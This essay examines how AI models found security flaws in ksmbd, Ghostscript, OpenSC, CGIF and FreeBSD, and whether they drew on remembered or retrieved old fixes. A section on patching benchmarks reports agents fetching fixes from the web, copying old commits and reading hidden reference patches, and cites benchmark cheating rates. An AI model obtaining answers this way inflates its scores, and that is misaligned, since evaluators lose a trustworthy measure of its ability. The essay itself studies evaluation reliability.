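On 5 May 2023, French (2023), in *[GIT PULL] ksmbd server fixes*, asked Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, to accept ten changes to ksmbd. Namjae Jeon, a ksmbd developer, had written all ten, and two of them concerned logoff.

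The first of these dealt with a race between session setup and logoff, now CVE-2023-32257. NVD's *CVE-2023-32257 Detail* attributes the flaw to a lack of proper locking, meaning the code did not stop two threads from working on the same object at once. Jeon's fix in *ksmbd* made the logoff handler look up the session again in case another request had deleted it. Zero Day Initiative's *Linux Kernel ksmbd Session Race Condition Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2023), an advisory published on 17 May, credits Quentin Minster with the discovery. By then French's list of fixes had been on a public mailing list for twelve days.

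The other change dealt with a client that closes a file on one connection while logging off on another. Jeon changed *ksmbd* so that the logoff handler waits for running requests on every connection bound to the session, not only its own. Judging from the code, this would have prevented the sequence o3 later described, because logoff would not have freed the user object until the other connection's request had finished.

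But the wait lasted only about six months before Jeon (2023) removed it from *ksmbd* on 31 October 2023. According to the commit message, ksmbd destroys a session only after the connections bound to it are gone, so logoff doesn't need to wait for them. That reasoning applies to the session but not to the user object inside it, which the logoff handler freed directly.

The next fix left a similar gap. NVD's *CVE-2024-50086 Detail* describes a use-after-free caused by another race between logoff and session setup. The kernel developer greg k-h (2024) circulated the patch, dated 8 October 2024, in an e-mail about older versions of Linux. It gives each session a reference count, a count of the requests using it, so that ksmbd does not free a session still in use. It also puts a lock, `session_lock`, around the line in the logoff handler that marks the session as expired. Both measures protect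 the session, but directly below the locked line, the handler still freed the user object without any protection.

So the flaw that o3 reported could count as a part of the problem that the 2024 repair missed. NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* gives session setup as an example of a request that may be running during logoff, and the 2023 and 2024 races involved the same two commands. The 2024 and 2025 flaws concern different objects in the code and needed different repairs, but a person comparing only the short descriptions could easily take them for the same bug.

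### What o3 could have remembered

Some of this history was public before o3's training cutoff and some was not:

| Date | Event | Before o3's cutoff of 1 June 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2023 | French submits the two logoff fixes | Yes |
| 17 May 2023 | Zero Day Initiative publishes its advisory | Yes |
| 31 October 2023 | Jeon removes the wait for other connections | Yes |
| 8 October 2024 | Patch for CVE-2024-50086 adds the lock and the reference count | No |
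| 25 April 2025 | Heelan's fix for the logoff flaw enters ksmbd | No |

o3 cannot have recalled a public record of the logoff flaw itself. It could have remembered the 2023 fixes, and perhaps also the October 2023 commit that removed the wait. That commit would have been especially useful. A model that remembered it would know that logoff no longer waited for other connections, which is a large part of the explanation that o3 gave. This is much more specific than class knowledge about use-after-free, even though it is not a memory of the target bug.

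The dates show that recall was possible, but not that it happened. OpenAI's documentation does not list what was in o3's training data, and a model does not retain every commit it was trained on. Even if o3 retained these commits, it might not have used them. A good reviewer who knew nothing about ksmbd's history could have found the flaw by asking which threads share the user object and what stops one of them from freeing it too early.

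Some details of o3's report must have come from the code in the prompt. The report mentions the session's reference count, which the October 2024 patch introduced, four months after the cutoff. It also shows the function that waits for running requests with a single argument, the current connection. Jeon (2024) gave the function that form in *ksmbd* in August 2024. This second detail is weaker evidence, because the function had taken a single argument before May 2023, and o3 might have seen that version in training.

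o3 therefore did see the 2024 fix, but as finished code, without the commit message that explained the problem. The code itself was a useful clue. Any careful reader of the file could have noticed that the lock covers one line but not the next few, which free memory, and asked why.

o3 may still have recalled earlier problems with logoff and examined that handler more closely as a result. A recall probe, asking o3 about the old fixes without showing it any code, might have helped show whether this happened, but Heelan doesn't report running one.

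The eight times o3 found the Kerberos flaw are clearer evidence of its skill than its discovery of the new flaw. None of the earlier logoff fixes deals with a failed Kerberos login that leaves an old pointer behind, so remembering them would have helped o3 less with that flaw. The new discovery is a more impressive practical result because nobody had shown Heelan where to look, but o3 may have had more relevant earlier fixes to draw on.

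### A reader's objection

In a comment on Heelan's post, a reader named Ryan disputed the claim that o3 had understood the code. He argued that language models only predict sequences of characters and do not reason, so it was no surprise that the new flaw was "semantically related" to the one Heelan had used as a test. He added that Heelan had technically made the discovery himself, while going through the model's false positives.

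Ryan mistakenly linked the discovery to the 28 false positives, which came from the smaller test. o3 found the new flaw in the larger one. Heelan deserves some of the credit because he had to recognise that the report was correct, but o3 had already located the flaw and explained its cause.

Ryan's point about similarity was better. Heelan had asked for one bug class in one module, and the code frees `sess->user` in only a few places, so any correct report was quite likely to resemble the Kerberos flaw. The same would be true of a report by a human reviewer with the same instructions, so the resemblance does not show that o3 was matching patterns instead of following the code. The prompt also contained no description of the Kerberos flaw from which o3 could have copied the idea.

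Heelan replied that by "comprehend" he meant only that o3 had solved the problem, and that he would say the same of a fuzzer that had solved it. He had given almost no thought to whether language models really reason. He found it more useful to treat the model like a fuzzer, as a way of "sampling from a distribution", and check its output. If the check was reliable, he wrote, it would not matter if 99% of the output were nonsense. He did not address the question of similarity. Ryan accepted Heelan's explanation and agreed that language models would have a place in finding bugs, but still worried that security teams would hand all of their analysis over to them.

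The number of runs Heelan's approach needs depends on how often a single run finds the flaw. If each run has an independent chance *p* of finding it, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At o3's rate of 8% in the smaller test, 28 runs give a 90% chance. At its 1% rate in the larger test, it takes 230 runs, though this figure is very uncertain because it rests on a single find.

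Running the model more often is easy, but each run can add false reports for someone to check. A fuzzer can use crashes to detect bugs, but o3 could not run ksmbd. A race may cause a crash only when the timing is right, so failing to trigger the crash does not prove the report wrong. Heelan had to judge the reports by reading them, which he could do because he already knew the code well.

The other way to reduce the work is to choose more carefully which code to give the model. A developer known as noperator later built Slice, a tool that combines conventional code analysis with a language model, and used it to find the Kerberos flaw again. One aim was to do this without the prior knowledge of the codebase that Heelan had used to decide what to put in the prompt. But the flaw was already public, and noperator knew what the tool was supposed to find.

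## Reading past fixes in Ghostscript and in a patching benchmark

Heelan gave o3 only the current code of ksmbd, so it could not look up the earlier fixes to the logoff handler. An agent working in a full copy of a project can usually read the whole commit history. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model had used an old fix to find a new flaw in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript documents. In October, researchers at Northwestern University described an agent that had also searched a project's history for an old fix, which they classed as a leak in their test. In either case, a good developer might also have searched the history for old fixes.

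### A missing check in Ghostscript

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of open-source projects. They supplied ordinary tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions for using them and no custom software for finding flaws. They focused on memory errors, which are relatively easy to confirm with a crash or a memory-checking tool, and people then validated the results. By the time of the report, they had found more than 500 flaws that they rated high severity.

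In Ghostscript, Claude first tried fuzzing and then manual analysis of the code, and neither produced a significant finding. It then read the commit history and found a commit that looked relevant to security. According to Cyber Security News, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Released with Improved Cybersecurity*, this commit had added a bounds check, a test that data stays inside the memory set aside for it, to code that handles fonts. Claude reasoned that the code must have been vulnerable without the check. It looked for other places that called the same function and found a call in the file `gdevpsfx.c` that had no such check. In outline, with invented names:

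```c
/* the code that the old commit repaired */
if (fits_on_stack(font))
    handle_font(font);

/* a call in another file, still without the check */
handle_font(font);
```

Claude then built a file that made Ghostscript crash, which confirmed the flaw.

The known flaw here was the one that the old commit had repaired. Ghostscript's developers knew about it, and anyone who read the repository could too. Claude chose to look in the project's history, whereas people had picked the commits for Big Sleep. Claude still had to recognise that the commit was important, work out what the check was for, find a call that lacked it and show that a document could trigger the error. The old commit left much less to do, because listing every call to a function takes one search.

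Unlike Big Sleep's SQLite bug, this one is a variant in the strict sense, because the same function lacked the same check. It may be the unrepaired part of the old flaw. If a single check inside the shared function would have protected both calls, the two flaws could count as one vulnerability under the CVE Program's rules. There was no official count on 20 February 2026, when Malcolm (2026) noted in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* that none of the three flaws Anthropic had described in detail seemed to have a CVE number. Ghostscript's developers had committed a fix but not yet released it.

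Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) cited the history search as an example of "new advanced reasoning skills" that led Claude to new ways of finding bugs. Variant analysis was an old method, but it was notable that Claude used it without being told to. Axios also reported that the model had no "specialized knowledge". That is a fair description of the instructions, but the repository contained a worked example of the same mistake that Claude went on to find.

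Carlini and colleagues picked this flaw and two others to show the advantages of language models over other tools. They do not say how many of the 500 flaws were found by starting from an old fix, or how many searches of a commit history found no flaw.

### Two flaws found without an old fix

In OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, fuzzing and manual analysis had also failed. Claude then searched the code for functions that programmers often misuse, such as `strcat`, which adds one piece of text to the end of another without checking that the result fits. Claude found several `strcat` calls in a row, all adding to a buffer that Cyber Security News puts at 4,096 bytes. Three pieces of 2,000 bytes each would overflow a buffer of that size.

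This lead came entirely from knowledge of a bug class. C programmers learn that `strcat` is risky, and a simple text search finds every use of it. It was harder to work out whether the text could grow too long. Carlini and colleagues say that fuzzers had rarely reached this line because so many conditions had to hold first.

A lead this general also produces many false alarms. Whoever proposed the change to OpenSC described `strcat` as "a magnet" for code-checking tools and CVEs, and suggested replacing it with a "safe" alternative. Schwartz (2026), a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo, quoted this in a reply to Malcolm and inferred that the maintainers had made the change only to stop the reports. That may explain why they accepted it, but it does not show that the overflow was impossible, so the fix alone is weak evidence either way. Anthropic says that it validated every flaw before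 reporting it.

Finding the flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images, required knowledge of LZW, the compression algorithm that GIF files use. LZW builds a table of sequences that have already occurred in the data and writes a short code when one occurs again, so the compressed data is normally smaller than the original. CGIF's programmers had assumed that this was always true. But the table has a fixed size, and when it is full, LZW writes an extra "clear" code. Claude realised that an image which filled the table could produce output larger than the input, which would overflow the output buffer.

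A fuzzer could have run every line and branch of CGIF without finding the overflow, because triggering it takes a particular sequence of operations. Carlini and colleagues were more surprised that Claude built an image that proved the flaw than that it found the flaw.

Of the three finds, CGIF is the best evidence of how the model would do on code with no helpful history. However, while the session log shows where the Ghostscript lead came from, it cannot show whether Claude worked out the CGIF flaw from its knowledge of LZW or remembered a similar mistake in another image library. Carlini and colleagues do not report a recall probe.

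### A benchmark of 112 repaired bugs

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), at Northwestern, tested how well agents repair flaws, not how well they find them. For *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, they collected 112 past bugs (25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust) from 84 open-source projects. For each bug, the agent received the code from before the fix and a description of the bug, and had to write a patch.

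Le and colleagues graded each patch in four steps. They rebuilt the program, ran it ten times on an input known to trigger the bug, ran the project's existing tests, and ran the tests the developers added when they fixed the bug. They included a bug in the set only if the developers' own patch passed all four steps.

The last step catches patches that stop a crash without properly fixing the program. In the programming language PHP, for example, the `range()` function crashed on certain mixtures of input types. A patch that rejects every such mixture stops the crash and passes the old tests. But PHP should accept some of them, such as a number with the text "0", and the developers' new test checks this.

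| Model | Patches that stopped the crash | Patches that passed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

For these scores, Le and colleagues took care to keep the existing fixes away from the agent. They replaced each project's commit history with a single commit containing the faulty code. The agent ran in a container (an isolated environment) that could connect to the model but not to the public internet. It also ran without administrator rights, so it could not open the files containing the developers' patch and tests. These controls could not remove what the models may have learned about the fixes in training.

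The scores still depended heavily on what the agent was told. With instructions for building and testing the program, Sonnet 4.0 stopped the crash in 23 of the 25 C and C++ cases, compared with 18 without them. For the Go bugs, adding a short program that triggered the flaw raised that number from 43 to 59 of 62, but the number of fixes that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of a few bugs means little, but the increase of 16 on the Go bugs is large for the same model on the same bugs.

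### Three agents that looked up the answer

Le and colleagues then relaxed the controls, or returned to an earlier version of their setup, to see how an agent could obtain an answer. They describe three such runs, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The scores above do not include these runs.

In one run, the agent had to repair `xz`, a Go package for compressed files, with web access. Its first four actions after reading the bug description were web requests, and the fourth fetched the fix. The agent later reported that its patch followed the approach of a fix in Go's standard library, and it cited the page it had fetched.

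Another agent had the full commit history of bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous markup from web pages. According to the bug description, the problem was a regression of issue 56, meaning an earlier bug had come back. The agent searched the history for that number and found the old fix, which contained the same change the developers later used for the new bug. It copied the change almost line for line. Le and colleagues call this a perfectly reasonable strategy and say a developer would have done exactly the same.

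The third agent, working on a bug in PHP, was allowed to read everything in its container. The researchers had told it to consult a directory for build instructions and similar information. A configuration file in that directory gave the location of the developers' patch, and the agent's edits were identical to that patch.

The `xz` and bluemonday patches passed the developers' tests as well as the crash test. Stricter grading with the developers' tests exposes superficial patches, but it doesn't detect copying, because an agent that copies the developers' own fix will pass them.

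### What a passing score was taken to mean

The searches in Ghostscript and bluemonday were more alike than their reception suggests. In both, the agent found a fix for an earlier bug and applied what it learned to code that still had the problem. They differed mainly in how much work remained. Claude did not know whether Ghostscript had another flaw or where it might be. The bluemonday agent started with a description of the bug and the number of the related issue, so it only had to write the repair, and the old commit supplied nearly all of it.

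The results also had different uses. The Ghostscript report let the maintainers fix a real flaw, however Claude had found it. The developers of bluemonday had fixed their bug years earlier, so the agent's run was useful only as evidence of how it would handle other bugs.

The bluemonday run is good evidence that the agent can repair a returning bug when the project has a record of the earlier repair. The agent did nothing wrong by searching the history, but because it did not need to devise a repair, its score is poor evidence that it can. People usually take a pass on a patching benchmark to show that ability. Similarly, the Ghostscript find does not prove that Claude can find such a flaw without a lead.

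### How often agents look up answers

Three runs are too few to tell how common this is. Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, used another agent to examine logs from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of general programming tasks. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of the tasks it solved. Cursor then blocked access to the commit history and restricted internet access.

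| Model | Score with access | Score with access restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

If Opus had been unable to solve any of that 63% without looking up the fix, its score would have dropped to about 32%. It lost much less because it apparently solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks anyway, though it may have remembered some of the fixes from training. Marking every run that looks up a fix as a failure would therefore understate an agent's ability, since the agent may be able to produce the fix unaided. The gap between the two models was also smaller with access, at 12 points instead of 19.

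NIST, the US standards agency, reports far lower rates from tests by its AI centre, CAISI. It calls this kind of lookup "solution contamination", although the answers do not come from training. In at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the model succeeded by cheating, as it did in at least 0.1% of those for another version of SWE-bench. The models and tests were different from Cursor's. The rate evidently varies too much with the setup for anyone to correct a score by subtracting a standard amount.

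Agents can also reach a published fix in many ways. CAISI found that some had installed a newer version of the software, which already contained the fix. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found that six left the full commit history in place and none blocked the network itself.

### Whether a test without history is realistic

One objection to deleting the history is that developers have it when they work, and so will an agent that a company uses. A test without it measures the agent under conditions it will rarely meet. The Ghostscript case supports this objection. Claude had already tried fuzzing and manual analysis without success, so it might well have failed a test that removed the history, even though it could find the flaw in practice.

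The objection is much weaker for fixes that came later. The developer who first repaired a bug had no existing fix to look up, so removing the fix makes the test more realistic. Superconductor, a company that found coding agents searching for the answers to its benchmark, deletes all history after the point where the task begins. Its agents can still read earlier commits, as a developer could.

This would not have changed the result for bluemonday, because the fix that the agent copied was older than the bug. Whether the test should include that fix depends on what the score is meant to predict. Suppose an agent repairs 70 of 100 bugs with the earlier history and 55 without it. The first score is a better guide to how the agent would perform at a company with a long record of past fixes, and the second at a company whose code is new. Le and colleagues recommend reporting scores with and without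 other aids, such as build instructions, and this would work equally well for history. The difference between the two scores would not measure copying alone, since old commits also help an agent understand why the code is written as it is.

Sometimes a test should give the agent access even to a later fix. People who maintain old versions of software often have to adapt a published fix to code that has since changed, and an agent meant for that job should be able to look the fix up.

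Another option is to leave the information available and discard the runs in which an agent used it. SecurityBrief UK reported that Off-By-1 Labs, part of the password-manager company 1Password, removed 400 patches from a study after flagging attempts to look up an existing fix. This method misses any attempts that go unnoticed. It can also distort the average if agents look up fixes mainly for hard bugs, because the remaining runs will then contain too many easy ones.

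*PatchBench* (2026) changes the bugs instead. It moves each old flaw into the newest version of the same project that can hold it, then alters the code so that the recorded fix no longer works. This is meant to stop models from succeeding by memory, but it should also make finding the old fix in the history less useful. An agent could still learn from that fix, but would have to adapt it to different code. The drawbacks are that people have to make these changes and write a new reference patch by hand, and that no developer ever introduced the resulting bug.

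## A FreeBSD bug that repeats a Kerberos bug from 2007

The agents that used old fixes for Ghostscript and bluemonday opened the project's history during the task, and their logs show this. A model that remembers a fix from training leaves no such record. The strongest evidence for this kind of recall is a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, CVE-2026-4747, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in early 2026. A function in MIT's version of the Kerberos login system had contained nearly the same flaw until 2007.

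Anthropic had shifted its focus to zero-days, flaws that nobody had reported, partly to rule out recall. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that such flaws could not have been in the training data, so "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine". The security firm Rival Security objected that the FreeBSD flaw repeats the Kerberos one, CVE-2007-3999, which probably was in the training data.

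### The same missing check in two functions

Both flaws are in code that handles remote procedure calls, which are requests from one computer for another to run a procedure. FreeBSD's file server and the server that administers MIT Kerberos both accept such calls. A security layer called RPCSEC_GSS adds a credential, which helps identify the sender, and a signature. To check the signature, the server rebuilds the start of the message in a 128-byte buffer on the stack.

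The server first writes eight 4-byte header fields, then copies in the credential, whose length the sender chooses. Code in another file rejects credentials longer than 400 bytes, but neither function checked whether the credential would fit in the rest of the buffer.

| | Calculation | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 8 × 4 | 32 |
| Space left for the credential | 128 − 32 | 96 |
| Largest possible overrun | 400 − 96 | 304 |

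The server copies the credential before checking the signature, so an attacker does not need to log in first, as MIT (2007) warned. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026) classifies the FreeBSD flaw as CWE-121 (stack buffer overflow), the same class of bug as in the earlier `greet` example.

Simplified, the repaired MIT function and the faulty FreeBSD function look like this:

```c
/* MIT Kerberos, after the 2007 repair */
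u_char rpchdr[128];
if (sizeof(rpchdr) < 32 + length)
    return FALSE;                   /* credential will not fit */
write_header(rpchdr);               /* 8 fields, 32 bytes */
memcpy(rpchdr + 32, credential, length);

/* FreeBSD, before March 2026 */
int32_t rpchdr[32];                 /* 32 numbers of 4 bytes: 128 */
write_header(rpchdr);
memcpy((char *)rpchdr + 32, credential, length);
```

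MIT needed two attempts to get the check right. Its first patch, on 4 September 2007, still allowed an overflow of 32 bytes, the size of the header. The patch had presumably compared the credential's size with that of the whole buffer. Kevin Coffman of the University of Michigan and two engineers at Sun, a computer maker, found the mistake, and MIT corrected the patch the next day.

### A common ancestor at the University of Michigan

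MIT's `svcauth_gss_validate` and FreeBSD's `svc_rpc_gss_validate` are too similar to be a coincidence. Both call the buffer `rpchdr`, write the same eight fields in the same order, and have a comment about reconstructing the header "for signing (from xdr_callmsg)".

The notices at the top of the two files show that both came from the same University of Michigan code. FreeBSD's `svc_rpcsec_gss.c`, which contains the flaw, has copyright notices from 2000 for the university and the programmer Dug Song. So does MIT's `svc_auth_gss.c`, a copy of which is now in FreeBSD's source code. Each file also has a label from Michigan's version-control system. FreeBSD's is for revision 1.27 of `svc_auth_gss.c`, from January 2002, and MIT's is for revision 1.28, from October 2002.

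FreeBSD inherited the code. On 6 August 2008, the developer Doug Rabson added RPCSEC_GSS to FreeBSD with a message saying that it was "based on an old implementation from the University of Michigan", with many changes and fixes of his own. He added a kernel version on 3 November 2008, according to another FreeBSD change log. MIT had already fixed the bug by then, but Rabson had started from a copy that was years older than the fix. The overflow was very probably in Michigan's original, since both MIT's and FreeBSD's versions had it.

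The FreeBSD code was inherited, so its flaw is closer to an unfixed copy of the old bug than to an ordinary variant, in which separate authors make the same mistake. The CVE Program's rules do not define when an edited copy stops counting as shared code. FreeBSD's developers assigned the flaw a new CVE number, which is reasonable after so many changes to the surrounding code, although the lines that cause the overflow had hardly changed.

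The code's ancestry also affects how useful it is to remember the Kerberos flaw. If the mistakes were independent, a reviewer would learn from it only that other RPCSEC_GSS servers were worth checking. With inherited code, a reviewer who remembered the flaw would already know the buffer, the dangerous line and the fix, but would still have to notice that FreeBSD's copy lacked the check and make sure that no other code blocked long credentials.

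This is a much closer match than the earlier logoff races in ksmbd, which involved different objects and needed different repairs.

### From resemblance to recall

Rival says that the two flaws resemble each other, which the source files confirm, and that Mythos Preview had probably seen the Kerberos flaw in training. The worry is that the model used what it had seen, and so looked better at finding new bugs than it was.

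None of this contradicts Anthropic's claim that the FreeBSD flaw was unreported, and the evidence for that claim is strong. FreeBSD (2026) published its advisory on 26 March, credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", and listed every supported version as affected. The maintainers are very unlikely to have left a known flaw of this kind in every supported version. Someone may have known about it privately, but a private discovery would not normally be in a model's training data.

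The Kerberos flaw was also very likely in Mythos Preview's training data. MIT's advisory and the repaired source file have both been public since 2007. The advisory names the function, gives the sizes of 128 and 400 bytes, and includes the patch. CERT/CC (2007), which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published a note that links to MIT's advisory and records Debian's repair. The flaw's presence in the training data is an inference, because Anthropic has not published a list of that data.

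Very little evidence supports the remaining claim, that the model used this memory. Anthropic has not published the log of the successful run or reported a recall probe for CVE-2007-3999. Even a full log might not show whether the model used the memory.

The proposed repair may contain one trace of the old fix. MIT's 2007 check calculated the space needed as `8 * BYTES_PER_XDR_UNIT + RNDUP(oa->oa_length)`, which is eight header fields plus the credential's length rounded up to a multiple of four bytes. *Unauthenticated remote code execution via svc_rpc_gss_validate stack overflow*, Anthropic's report to FreeBSD, suggests a larger buffer, with a size based on the nearly identical expression `8*BYTES_PER_XDR_UNIT + RNDUP(MAX_AUTH_BYTES)`.

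That is suggestive but weak evidence. A programmer who knew this kind of code could easily write the same expression, since the faulty function already uses `RNDUP` and the other name is a standard constant. The fixes also differ, since MIT rejected credentials that were too long while Anthropic suggested making room for them. Carlini also told FreeBSD that he had written the e-mail himself, so the expression may be his and not the model's.

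The bug can also be found from the code alone. The code copies data into a small buffer and lets the sender choose the length, and a reviewer who knows to look for stack overflows would examine that line. Mythos Preview found much harder flaws in the same project, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that occurs only when two comparisons give results that should be impossible together. A model that can work that out probably did not need to remember the Kerberos advisory to find the FreeBSD flaw, though it may have remembered it.

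### The repaired copy in FreeBSD's own code

Anthropic's set-up rules out some other ways the old flaw could have reached the model. Each agent worked in a container with no internet connection, so it could not look up MIT's advisory. The prompt was essentially a request to find a vulnerability, plus a request to write an attack, and it contained no seed. Carlini and colleagues assigned each agent a different file to focus on, and the agents found the FreeBSD flaw after several hours of scanning hundreds of kernel files.

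The project's own files are harder to rule out as the agent's source. The FreeBSD change log *librpcsec_gss* records that a developer replaced one of FreeBSD's security libraries with MIT's version on 7 August 2025. A recent copy of FreeBSD's source code can therefore contain both the faulty function and MIT's repaired one. An agent that searched the whole tree for similar code could have found the missing check there, without recalling it from training.

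It is unclear whether the agents had that copy. Anthropic tested the attack on FreeBSD 14.4 and checked that the flaw was also present in several other branches, including the main development branch. Anthropic does not say which branch the agents read when they found the flaw, or whether any of them opened MIT's file, which the session log would show.

### What Rival's critics and allies have said

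*FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (flyingpenguin, 2026) goes further than Rival. It traces both functions to Michigan, states as fact that the training data contains the 2007 fix, and concludes that the discovery was "just retrieval". The ancestry is right, but it shows only that recall was possible, as with o3 and the old ksmbd fixes.

The same post argues that the flaw was easy to find, since small, cheap models can also detect it. This makes the claim about retrieval less convincing. If a small model can recognise the overflow by reading the function, Mythos Preview could have done so too, and memory is not needed to explain the result. The two arguments are compatible only if the small models also used memory, or if memory helped Mythos Preview choose the function.

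Two e-mails from Carlini, summarised by flyingpenguin, are the nearest thing to a reply from Anthropic. Carlini confirmed that he had used Mythos Preview. He had changed the target of a Linux set-up to FreeBSD and started the search, and the model found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. He also said that Anthropic had presented the case mainly to show that the model could write an attack. That is a fair answer to people who say that the flaw was easy to detect, but it does not address whether the model remembered the Kerberos flaw.

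Rival also attributes the phrase "the first remote kernel exploit both discovered and exploited by an AI" to Anthropic. It comes from Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026), where it follows "To our knowledge". This mistake doesn't affect the comparison of the two flaws.

Rival still describes the result as worrying, and it would not be harmless even if it came from recall. Programmers have copied open-source code for decades, and a fix in one copy often doesn't reach the others. A model that could match old advisories to unpatched copies would be useful to both maintainers and attackers, even if it never found a new kind of mistake.

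### Eight models and one function

The evidence that small models can detect the flaw comes from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes extracting the faulty function and giving it to eight models, all much smaller or cheaper than Mythos Preview. He told the models that the function handled credentials from the network and that the credential's length came from the incoming message. Each model had no tools and received a single prompt asking it to assess the function for vulnerabilities.

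All eight models reported the overflow. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time. It correctly calculated that 96 bytes were left in the buffer and that the overflow could reach 304 bytes. Another model, DeepSeek R1, put the remaining space at 88 bytes. Fort considers this arguably the most precise answer, reasoning that the header also includes the credential's type and length. But those two fields are already among the eight header fields in the source code, so 96 is correct.

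The result shows that a model does not need to be very capable to recognise the flaw when given the right function. It does not show whether the models recognised a kind of mistake or remembered the Kerberos bug, because both would produce the same answer. The function contains a textbook stack overflow and is nearly a copy of a function whose flaw has been public since 2007, so all eight models could have learned about both stack overflows and the Kerberos bug.

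The correct figure of 304 bytes does not settle the question either. MIT's advisory gives only the sizes 128 and 400, so GPT-OSS-20b probably calculated 304 itself. But the 400-byte limit is not in the function, so the model must have got it from the context Fort supplied or from its knowledge of remote procedure calls. Any specialist might know that limit without having heard of the Kerberos bug.

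A better test would put the same mistake into an invented function with new names and a different purpose, and compare how often the models find it there and in the original. If they found it just as often, they would not need to recall the old bug. But even a large drop would be hard to interpret unless the invented function was as easy to read as the original.

Fort also tested the models on the OpenBSD flaw, and only one of the eight explained it fully. This does not help distinguish the two possibilities, because the FreeBSD flaw resembles a published bug but is also much simpler than the OpenBSD one.

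### What the isolated function leaves out

Fort's test removes most of the search. Mythos Preview's agents had to go through hundreds of files, whereas Fort gave his models a single function that he knew to be faulty. He also told them that a sender controls the credential's length. In a real search, a model has to find that out by following the data from the network through other files, and then check what limits those files place on the length.

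Fort acknowledges that he did not test discovery across a whole codebase. He argues that a good system can narrow the search and pass suitable pieces of code to a cheap model. Commenters in a forum discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, objected that isolating the code makes the task far easier.

After a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort ran a second experiment, giving six of the models both the vulnerable and repaired versions three times each.

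| Model | Flagged the faulty version | Flagged the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The models flagged the faulty function in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18. Three of them flagged both versions every time, so their verdict alone can't be used to tell whether the code is safe. In a search of hundreds of files, mostly without serious flaws, models like these could produce so many false reports that a correct one would be hard to find. Fort concedes that his prompt probably encouraged the models to look for vulnerabilities, and says that the rest of the system has to filter out such errors.

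The false reports could reflect recall, since a model that recognised the function from the old advisory might miss the new check. But a model that treats every copy into a stack buffer as unsafe would make the same mistake. According to Fort, the models supported their false reports with incorrect arguments about negative lengths, which are impossible here because FreeBSD stores the length as an unsigned number. It seems more likely that the models were searching for any plausible flaw than recalling the Kerberos bug, which had a much simpler explanation.

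AISLE's later *System Over Model* describes a tool that does some of the search itself, using small models to scan whole files at about a minute per file. It can cover a thousand-file codebase in ten minutes by processing 100 files at once. Its prompts are tuned for memory mistakes in C and C++, so people still supply some of the knowledge of bug classes, but they no longer have to pick out the faulty function.

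### Eighteen years of public warnings

MIT's advisory was public for about eighteen and a half years before FreeBSD repaired its bug, and nobody reported the connection between the two flaws in that time. So even if Mythos Preview remembered the Kerberos flaw, it applied that memory where human reviewers had not.

People had ordinary reasons to miss the bug. FreeBSD did not yet have the code when MIT issued its warning in September 2007. MIT did warn that other programs might be affected, but only if they used MIT's own library, and FreeBSD had taken its code from Michigan. Someone checking FreeBSD against the advisory could therefore have reasonably decided that it did not apply. When FreeBSD later imported MIT's repaired copy, developers had another chance to compare the two functions, but they could copy in a large library without reading every function in it.

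Carlini seems not to have known about the Kerberos flaw when he reported the FreeBSD one on 19 March 2026. He told FreeBSD that he was about 99% sure but uneasy, because such a simple bug "feels like something that would have been caught". If he had known that the bug had already been caught and fixed in Kerberos, in nearly the same function, he would probably have mentioned it, because it would have supported his report.

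The long delay is weak evidence that the flaw was hard to recognise, and better evidence that nobody had read this function looking for such a flaw or compared it with MIT's. Carlini and colleagues similarly conclude that models can check even the files that people skip because they assume someone else has already looked.

If recall helped Mythos Preview, it would have helped most with deciding where to look. But Anthropic's set-up already gave the agents much of that guidance. Before the search, Claude rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and the agents started with the highest-rated files. Carlini and colleagues give files that process raw data from the internet and files that handle user authentication as examples of a 5. The faulty FreeBSD file does both, so it would probably have ranked near the top even if the model had never heard of the Kerberos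 bug.

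## Asking models which of 21 test bugs they remember

It is unclear whether Mythos Preview remembered the Kerberos flaw when it searched FreeBSD, partly because Anthropic did not report asking it. In Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026), researchers tested a series of Claude models on 21 old bugs and separately asked each model what it remembered about them. The results allow a rough comparison between bugs the models remembered and bugs they did not.

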